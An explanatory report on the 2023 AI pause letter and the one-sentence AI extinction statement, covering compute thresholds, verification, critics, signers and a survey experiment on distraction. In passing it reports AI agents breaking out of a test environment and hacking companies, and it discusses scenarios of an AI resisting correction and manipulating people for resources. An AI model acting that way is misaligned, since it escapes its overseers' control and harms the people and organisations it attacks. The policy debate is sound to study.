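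The letter also contains a list of measures for developers and policymakers to work on in parallel:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
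- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

None of these depends on a pause, and several were already under discussion in Brussels and Washington.

The letter ended by noting that society had paused other dangerous technologies. Its examples, again in a footnote, were human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. The last example suggests that six months was optimistic, since the American government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in October 2014 while it worked out new rules and did not lift the halt until December 2017.

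### Measuring and checking a pause

The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring this by the total computation used to train a model, which most researchers considered a good proxy for how capable the model would be. A pause could then cover every training run above some threshold. Governments later used the same proxy, for example in the European Union's AI Act.

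One difficulty was that OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took. The policy paper relies on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took roughly eight times as much as the next-largest model, Google's Minerva. If that was right, a threshold at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI from scaling up, while every other company could still have multiplied its largest training run by about eight.

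Computation is also an imperfect measure of capability, because better algorithms produce more capable systems with the same computation. A fixed threshold would therefore allow more capable systems every year, though this matters less for a six-month pause than for one lasting several years.

Checking compliance would have been harder, and the letter does not name anyone to do it. In its policy paper, the Future of Life Institute proposed that governments monitor the use of computing power in data centres on their territory. Chip makers would build in firmware (software inside the chip) that alerted regulators to large unauthorised training runs, an idea from Yonadav Shavit at Harvard. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to identify their large customers. The institute argued that computing power is easier to control than data, talent or algorithms, because it is measurable and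 comes through a highly centralised supply chain. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months.

No country had such a system in March 2023. The United States required licences to export advanced chips to certain destinations, but it did not track who was gathering them inside the country, and Chinese companies were getting round the rules by renting computing power from cloud providers. The signers wanted the pause to be verifiable, but the means of verifying it were among the things governments were supposed to build during the pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later noted that satellites can spot the largest data centres, but a satellite image would not show whether the chips inside were training a new model or running an existing one for customers. In the short run, a pause would have relied on company announcements, outside auditors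 and employees willing to report a breach.

The Future of Life Institute gave two accounts of what the six months were for. In the letter, labs and experts were to use the time to write safety protocols. In the FAQ, the institute still hoped mainly that racing companies would stop and coordinate, but it conceded that the wider governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and wrote that the call for a pause could help "channel the political will" for them. In the policy paper, it made a similar admission and argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. Six months was therefore a minimum, and probably too short for most of the measures listed. The signers did not specify what should happen if the time ran out before the protocols were ready.

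The case for asking everyone to pause at once was stronger. The institute believed that the companies would like to pause but feared losing ground to competitors. If so, no company gains much by stopping alone, but all of them might accept a halt that also bound their rivals. The weak point is again verification, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating still has the same reason to continue.

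### Press reception and objections

The letter was immediately big news, mostly because of who had signed it. Fortune (2023) led its report on 29 March with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and counted more than 1,100 signers. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute reported 27,565 signers, about 87% of the total it reported three years later.

The coverage soon turned critical. Some names on the early list of signatories were false. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* focused on longtermism, a view held by many of the campaign's supporters that protecting the far future is a moral priority of our time. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that researchers cited in the letter's footnotes disagreed with it.

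**Present harms.** The best known of these researchers were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that comes first in the letter's first footnote. In a joint statement, quoted at length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the phrase "powerful digital minds" encourages people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and draws attention away from the companies, which they accused of exploitative practices and of rapidly centralising power. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, argues that the harms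 follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

The institute said in its FAQ that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, that work on present and future harms was "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported the AI Act. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a paper meant claiming its support only for the sentence that cited it. The FAQ's reply is convincing for the governance measures, since auditing and liability would also apply to products already in use, but much less so for the pause, which would have left those products running. The critics also had a point about the letter's text, which does not mention discrimination or the people who label training data for low pay.

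Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cites, made a different complaint. She had argued that existing AI could already worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change. She therefore shared some of the letter's fears, but a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not address the systems she had studied.

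In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor matched each of the pause letter's rhetorical questions with a problem they considered real. They worried less about floods of propaganda, because disinformation is harder to spread than to write, and more about people trusting wrong answers from AI. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to shift power from workers to companies, as was already happening with artists, but not to eliminate all jobs. They also thought that fears of losing control of civilization diverted resources from fixing security holes in existing chatbots.

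Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that a pause could contain the technology. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, and knowledge of how to build them was already widespread. A compressed version of a Meta model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, could run on a 2020 laptop. They believed new capabilities and risks would come mainly from connecting models to other software, which a limit on training would not affect. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant.

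The institute could reply that it asked only for a limit on the largest training runs, which no laptop can perform. Cheap copies show that old capabilities spread quickly, but frontier companies still needed enormous data centres to go further, and a limit could have slowed them. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that connecting models to tools would bring new dangers. Their distinction between real security problems and speculative loss of control has held up less well, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked companies in 2026, which was both a security failure and a small-scale loss of control.

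Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for "too little to solve it". Writing in TIME on the day of the launch, he said that a six-month moratorium was better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. His main concern was what would happen once AI became smarter than people, and he warned that a lab might cross the critical threshold without noticing. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be prepared to enforce it by bombing data centres that violated it.

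If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a six-month pause would mostly have postponed it, because nobody expected to learn how to control superintelligence by September 2023. But a first pause might have made a second one easier by showing that companies could stop and by creating ways to check that they had. His colleague Nate Soares, who ran the same institute and was about as pessimistic, did sign the letter. The two seem to have disagreed more about tactics than about the risk.

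**Harm to research.** Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, called the proposal a terrible idea because better models would help people in education, health care and other fields. He saw no realistic way to stop every team without government intervention, and he thought it would set an awful precedent for governments to halt a technology they did not understand. He and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against the pause in an online discussion on 7 April. LeCun was willing to regulate products but not research, which he considered necessary for making AI safer. Because human-level AI did not exist yet, he compared planning its safety to asking engineers in 1930 how to make jet engines safe.

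Tegmark disputed the line between products and research in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, an interview with Albergotti (2023) for the news site Semafor. He wanted AI companies to convince a regulator that a system was safe before selling it, as drug companies must. When Albergotti asked whether that would be too late for a system that was dangerous as soon as it existed, Tegmark pointed to experiments on deadly viruses, where governments regulate the research itself. His disagreement with LeCun depends mainly on when a model can do harm. Rules for products are enough if it can do harm only once customers use it, but not if it can do harm while its developers are training or testing it.

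The loss of benefits that Ng pointed to would have been real but limited, since companies could have kept building applications with GPT-4 during the six months. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the AI non-profit EleutherAI, raised a more difficult objection in September 2023. She argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so companies could jump ahead when it ended, and society would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady. She also thought that safety researchers learn most from working with the newest models. Her first argument is weak against a six-month pause, because little hardware accumulates in that time, but it becomes stronger with each year added to the pause.

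Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, and he had concrete grounds. An early version stated that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman said in April that it was not and would not be for some time. He added that the company was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues, and that the letter left these out. The proposed threshold therefore did not cover much of what OpenAI, its most obvious target, was doing. Counting computation, as the FAQ suggested, made the demand more precise but did not solve this problem, because a company can give an existing model new abilities without another giant training run. On the other hand, OpenAI did not promise to refrain from training a larger model that spring, although it would have given up little by doing so if it had no plans to train one.

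*The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a short essay, argues that a halt at GPT-4's level would freeze OpenAI's best model while other companies, including some whose staff had signed the letter, caught up. BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the pause unrealistic and said it "played into the hands of bad actors", as Fortune (2023) reported in July. Many American critics saw China as the rival to worry about.

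The Future of Life Institute argued in its FAQ that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Tegmark told Albergotti that the problem of competition with China was "overhyped" and a favourite argument of lobbyists. He said that China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had, because the Communist Party was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He thought each government could restrain its own companies out of self-interest, then negotiate with the others.

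The institute's first answer is plausible only for a short pause, yet the institute admitted that its programme would take longer than six months. Its second answer holds only if governments believe that advanced AI is likely to be uncontrollable. A government that expects its engineers to keep control will still want to be first. Neither answer deals with OpenAI's American rivals, who could have used the pause to catch up with GPT-4. The institute might accept that outcome, since its aim was to stop anyone from going beyond GPT-4, but the prospect gave OpenAI an obvious reason to refuse.

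### What happened in the six months

None of the leading companies paused. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Google announced that month that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most tests.

Musk did not slow down either. He had registered an AI company in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter's date, and he announced it as xAI in July. Its first chatbot, Grok, came out in November. By building a new competitor during the months for which he had asked the industry to pause, Musk made it easier for critics to dismiss the letter as an attempt to slow down OpenAI. Tegmark called that idea "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in the drafting. It is also consistent to want everyone to stop but to compete if they don't,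 as the heads of other labs have argued.

In September 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious but afraid of looking like scaremongers, and he was overwhelmed by the letter's success in doing so. He told MIT Technology Review much the same in an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, but added that the companies were "still going full steam ahead" and that America had no meaningful regulation.

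The FAQ's remark about channelling political will dates from the week of the launch, so Tegmark was not simply rewriting history when he later described the letter's goal. Jaan Tallinn, another founder of the institute, also said that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded. Tegmark's account still deserves some suspicion, because he gave it after the letter had missed its stated goal and because "immediately" is an odd word to choose for a pause that nobody expects. If the organisers mainly wanted a debate, that would help explain why they left the threshold and the verification so vague. Signers who hoped for an actual halt had backed a demand that one of its chief organisers did not expect to succeed.

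For the six-month anniversary, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) collected statements from prominent signers. Bengio welcomed a "groundswell of alarm" and found governments open to dialogue. Russell compared humanity before the letter to someone who answers an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office message, and thought governments had now at least read the email. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", with no new laws and no big company committed to revealing its training data. The institute listed parliamentary hearings, White House meetings and a stricter draft of the AI Act as developments since the letter, but the letter may not have been the only cause, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed politicians.

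Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, reviewed the letter after one year in *The Pause Letter*. He wrote that the companies had "if anything" sped up, with vast investments in infrastructure to train even larger systems, and concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". The letter was a request to the labs, with governments as a fallback, but Aguirre now addressed lawmakers first.

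Aguirre also thinks the letter changed the institute. Its earlier public positions, on autonomous and nuclear weapons, had not contradicted the aims of the big AI companies so directly. He told Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that the institute had done more advocacy since the letter and still wanted a pause. He no longer specified a number of months, and said the pause should last until there was a much better system for managing the risks. He also said nobody should build superintelligence without very strong safety guarantees, which he said were not yet possible.

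## The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Unlike the earlier letter, it did not ask anyone to pause.

The Center for AI Safety introduced the statement with a preamble more than three times as long. In it, the center acknowledged that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI", and said it aimed to create common knowledge of how many people took the most severe ones seriously. This aim explains why the center published the statement but doesn't support its claim. Neither the preamble nor the statement explains how AI could kill everyone or estimates how likely that is.

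### How the sentence came about

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. In 2012 he learned about deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures, and realised that it might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping to hear that experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction. Krueger later told Canadian parliamentarians that he found nobody was really thinking about it, and that researchers feared for their careers if they brought it up.

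In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 comment article for *New Scientist*, Krueger (2023) asked why more experts were not speaking up. He began with a recent White House briefing at which the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed at a question about AI killing everyone on Earth. According to the Center, he suggested a single sentence instead of another long letter because more people could agree on it.

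Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune that the text was kept short because long statements can bury their main message and "people might object to small details". He also told the New York Times that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The aim was to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the specific dangers or about what to do. Hendrycks left policy for later, hoping the statement would prompt more thought about which policies could reduce the risk.

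These interviews account for the statement's length but not its exact wording. Notably, it compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war but not to climate change. This surprised one reader of the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, who argued that climate change was the one major risk the world was handling well, so grouping AI with two neglected risks was not very reassuring. Another replied that in the United States, a comparison with climate change would have drawn attacks from both sides. The right would have taken it as proof that AI risk was fake, and the left as proof that the signers did not care enough about the climate. If that is correct, mentioning climate change would have reduced the number of signatures.

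The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several big AI companies, where some employees signed. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He told Roose that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

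"Coming-out" describes the employees better than it describes Sam Altman, the most famous of their bosses. Two weeks before the launch, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". A week later, he and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed an international safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to control the use of nuclear weapons. Signing was a bigger step for a researcher whose employer and colleagues had never discussed the subject.

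### Company heads on the two lists

More than 350 people had signed the statement by its launch. It made news because the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of three frontier AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The third winner of that Turing Award, Yann LeCun, did not sign and regularly dismissed such warnings on Twitter. The Center's press release pointed out that no leader of Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed either. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or its AI partner Hugging Face. The Decoder also noticed that Gary Marcus had not signed, although he had signed the pause letter and had just asked the Senate for more regulation.

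The heads of AI companies divided very differently over the two texts.

| Company head | Company | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | xAI, then newly registered | Yes | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | No | No |

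Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement but not the call for a pause, which would have restricted their companies. They may have believed the warning and thought a pause was the wrong response. They may also have liked a statement that required nothing of them. David Meyer, who covered the launch for Fortune, thought the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for them. The signatures fit both explanations, and the same person could have had both motives.

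Musk's absence is harder to interpret, because he had warned about extinction for years and is very unlikely to have rejected the claim. Some readers of the launch post guessed that the organisers had not asked him because he was too controversial, or because reporters would have written only about him if he had signed.

### The front pages

The statement was front-page news in Britain the next morning. The BBC's press review, *'Covid cover-up' and 'AI extinction fears'*, shows that The Times led with "AI pioneers fear extinction", the Daily Mail with "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'" and the i with "AI creators fear the extinction of humanity". According to the Guernsey Press's *What the papers say* (2023), the main competing story was a row about Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages, while the Daily Star led with a whale suspected of spying for Russia. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety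 Newsletter #9* listed CNN, Fox News and Bloomberg among other outlets that covered the statement.

Most of these headlines combined the word "extinction" with the news that the warning came from the people building the technology. That distinguished the story from the one in March. Roose wrote that industry leaders were, unusually, arguing that their own products posed grave risks and needed tighter regulation, while many were "furiously racing" to build those products faster than their competitors.

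The headlines also went further than the text. *Cooking the Books 1*, a column in a British socialist magazine, objected that the 22 words do not say that AI could lead to extinction. This is too strict, since nobody can mitigate a risk that does not exist, but the column was right that the sentence does not specify what the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably call it a global priority without fearing it in the way the headlines suggested.

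Hendrycks had left scenarios and remedies out of the statement so that nobody could object to them, but newspapers added both within a day. According to the BBC's review, the i reported that the statement expressed concern about quickly built weapons of mass destruction, destabilised governments, censorship and people "enfeebled" by their dependence on machines. None of this is in the statement, though the Center discussed similar dangers elsewhere on its website. The Times wrote that AI would be as great a threat as nuclear war unless governments regulated it.

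The Center also encouraged the stronger reading by titling its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That title compares the size of the two dangers, whereas the signers agreed only that the two should get similar attention. Hendrycks wrote even more bluntly, in an email quoted in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". Most signers had probably not seen either wording when they signed.

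### What a short text gains and loses

People can sign a text that combines a claim with a demand only if they accept both. The pause letter had faced this problem. The Verge noted in *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* that some experts thought the letter overstated the risk, while others agreed about the risk but not the remedy.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 1,000 experts see a text and sign it if they agree with everything in it. Of these, 700 accept the claim that AI could cause extinction and 400 accept the demand for a pause, including 300 who accept both.

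| Text (invented example) | Signers | Signers who accept the claim | Signers who accept the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 700 | 700 | 300 |
| Demand only | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Claim and demand | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Suppose 700 of 1,000 experts worry about extinction from AI, but 400 of those 700 oppose a pause. If the organiser publishes the warning together with a demand for a pause, only 300 sign, and a reader may conclude that 30% of experts are worried when the true figure is 70%. Without the demand, all 700 sign, which gives a much better picture of what experts believe about the danger.

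The drawback is that a signature is weak evidence of which policy the signer supports. Of the 700 experts who sign the claim, 300 want a pause, or about 43%, compared with 40% of all 1,000 experts. Learning that someone has signed therefore raises the probability that they support a pause by only three percentage points. A campaigner who cited the 700 signatures to a government as support for a pause would be wrong about 400 of the signers.

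A statement that combined the claim with a demand would lose few signers if nearly everyone who accepted the claim also accepted the demand. Signing the short statement would then also be better evidence of what people wanted. In 2023, however, prominent people who were worried about AI disagreed sharply about the pause requested in the March letter. Altman thought the letter lacked technical nuance. Hinton thought a halt was futile, telling CNN that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (quoted in Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). He was also still a Google employee in March and was avoiding public criticism of any company. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter's demand was too weak. All three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, but any demand that satisfied Yudkowsky would have driven the other two away.

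The statement's weak wording also hides disagreement about how likely extinction is. It gives no probability, so anyone who thinks the risk is high enough to deserve attention can agree with it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson signed it after recently estimating a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. Yudkowsky considered extinction by far the most likely outcome if companies built superintelligence with current methods. Both views justify making the risk a priority, but they have very different implications for how much people should give up to avoid it.

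An organiser could avoid much of the problem by publishing the claim and the demand separately and letting people sign either or both. Readers would then see all the numbers in the example, including the overlap. One drawback for a campaign is that opponents would also see how many worried experts had declined to support its policy. The pause letter and the extinction statement are a rough version of this test, but the organisers approached different people, two months apart, and anybody could sign the first online. A survey with separate questions would be better because it would also count people who reject both.

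Whether the statement should have been so short depends on what the Center wanted. A short text was clearly better for creating common knowledge, since a worried researcher needs to know how many colleagues share the worry and can consider remedies later. It was a poor choice for putting pressure on a government or company. The preamble mentions only the first aim. The text became a problem mainly when people used the signatures to support particular policies.

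### What the signers meant

Several signers have explained what they had in mind, and their explanations differ about as much as the example would lead one to expect.

Altman wanted to keep building AI under supervision. Besides the international organisation, he supported requiring makers of the most powerful models to get a government licence, and he called for more cooperation among the leading companies and more technical research. Hinton told the Washington Post that superintelligence might be only 20 years away and that people should start discussing its risks now, but he did not think anyone could stop progress.

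Krueger now calls for the kind of action that the sentence left out. In his testimony to the Canadian parliament, he urged immediate international action to slow or pause AI development, because he thought superintelligence was perhaps five years away and nobody knew how to control it. If necessary, he would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He also considers the original wording too mild. In January 2026, he dropped its comparison with other risks in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), arguing that all other efforts at resilience are pointless if humanity dies out.

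Bill McKibben, a prominent environmentalist, gave a reason for signing that had little to do with the technology. He told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, signed the statement, but two days after its launch he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

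Schneier's mistake is understandable. The sentence sets extinction from AI beside "other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. A reader who takes the comparison as the main point can conclude that AI might be terrible but survivable. His mistake does not show that many signers misread the text, and most of the best-known ones had discussed extinction elsewhere. But it does show that a careful professional can misread even a 22-word statement, so its brevity does not guarantee that all signers understood it the same way.

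The Center for AI Safety called the text an "AI Extinction Statement" in its press release, but the page with the signatures, as archived on 31 May 2023, had the vaguer heading "Statement on AI Risk". Neither that heading nor the preamble contains the word "extinction", so a hurried reader would have seen it only once before reaching the names.

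## Objections to the extinction framing and to the signers' motives

The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI educator Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had also criticised the pause letter, responded to the extinction statement on the day it came out. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that it is not, and that the executives who had signed the statement were not behaving as if they believed it.

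### The wording

Lazar and colleagues argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In May 2023, COVID-19 was still spreading and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They suspected that most signers expected runaway AI only after an unforeseeable scientific advance, and Schneier, who had signed, agreed. If so, they argued, harms that AI was already causing should come first. They also thought the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" suggested a machine acting on its own, although a malicious or careless person could do the same damage with AI's help much sooner.

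The one-sentence statement gives no mechanism, probability or date for extinction. A week after it appeared, Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the signers but did not see how AI could cause extinction. A law professor writing in Undark thought most signers were sincere but also asked them how it could happen. The statement's vagueness also allowed people with very different expectations to sign. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the text "a tent large enough to include me".

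The 22-word statement is also hard to refute because its argument has no steps to examine. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two later works link by link, the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. This is possible because both works set out a chain of events, which the statement does not.

The usual reply is that the sentence was meant to state a priority, and the arguments are elsewhere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to extinction in the literature. People could use AI to make weapons such as new pathogens, or an AI system could pursue its own goals and resist correction. The first route partly answers Lazar and colleagues, since the statement covers a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help.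 There is also some evidence for this route, since researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system for discovering medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, though that is a long way from killing everyone.

Some sceptics argue that a route to extinction can be described and still be very unlikely, because people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker simply advises against building one. Blake Richards and others add that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for electricity and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system better than humans at planning and persuasion could earn money, manipulate people and get its resources in other ways. They are more confident that people could intervene before anyone builds such a system.

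This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. It does not show how soon a real system would have those abilities, or whether its developers would notice in time. But Pinker's advice is also a weak objection to the extinction statement. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and making sure that nobody does would require the kind of political effort the signers wanted from governments.

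Another objection to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is that those have killed people, whereas AI has not yet driven anything extinct. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that cold could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual chance at about 1 in 100.

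Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk should be even lower for a technology that threatens the whole species. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger would therefore have to show that it is tiny, which is much harder than showing that it is unproven. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average.

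One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Price accepts the point in general and says people have to rely on experts to tell serious warnings from invented ones. He adds that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, as in the 2022 survey the Future of Life Institute cited.

These numbers are opinions. The Challenger engineers had designed the part they were worried about, but nobody has built a superintelligence. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate the risk and spend money on reducing it, but it doesn't establish how much economic growth or medical progress a government should give up. The contrast with nuclear war is also weaker than it looks. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so its effects on humanity as a whole are also a forecast, though one based on two destroyed cities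 and hundreds of measured tests.

The critics are right that the one-sentence statement gives readers no reason to believe it beyond who signed it, so the case for it depends unusually heavily on whether the signers deserve trust.

### Distraction from present harms

Emily Bender, one of the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers, compared the signers to villains in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*. In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, wasted energy, bias and polluted information. *No need to wait for the future*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar case, giving the example that a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

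The most influential version was Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also argued that talk of doomsday lets a small, uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

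Defenders answer that people can work on both present and future harms. Dan Hendrycks said it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Brauner and Chan (2023) took the same position in TIME's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Price adds that rules made now will constrain later choices, so regulators need to consider both together. These arguments show that people can address both kinds of harm, but critics claim that in practice people choose between them.

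Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in PNAS, describes three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. All the participants came from the survey platform Prolific, and nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

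Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, the group that read about catastrophe should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

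| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
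| Present harms: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance. By convention, researchers count a P value below 0.05 as significant.

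The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, including the only significant one. The theory that extinction warnings distract people from present harms predicts that these estimates would fall.

The exception is the perceived impact of present harms, which fell by 0.42 in May, just short of statistical significance, and rose slightly in June. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the June estimate a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. That is fairly reassuring about Americans, but the June experiment had no British participants, so an effect in Britain alone remains possible.

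Whichever headlines they had read, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone picturing the death of everyone should have rated its impact higher than that of biased software, so some participants may not have taken the question literally.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than some readers drew. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But participants read five headlines once, while the public heard about AI doom for months. Participants can also give every risk a high rating. The two political scientists did ask some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

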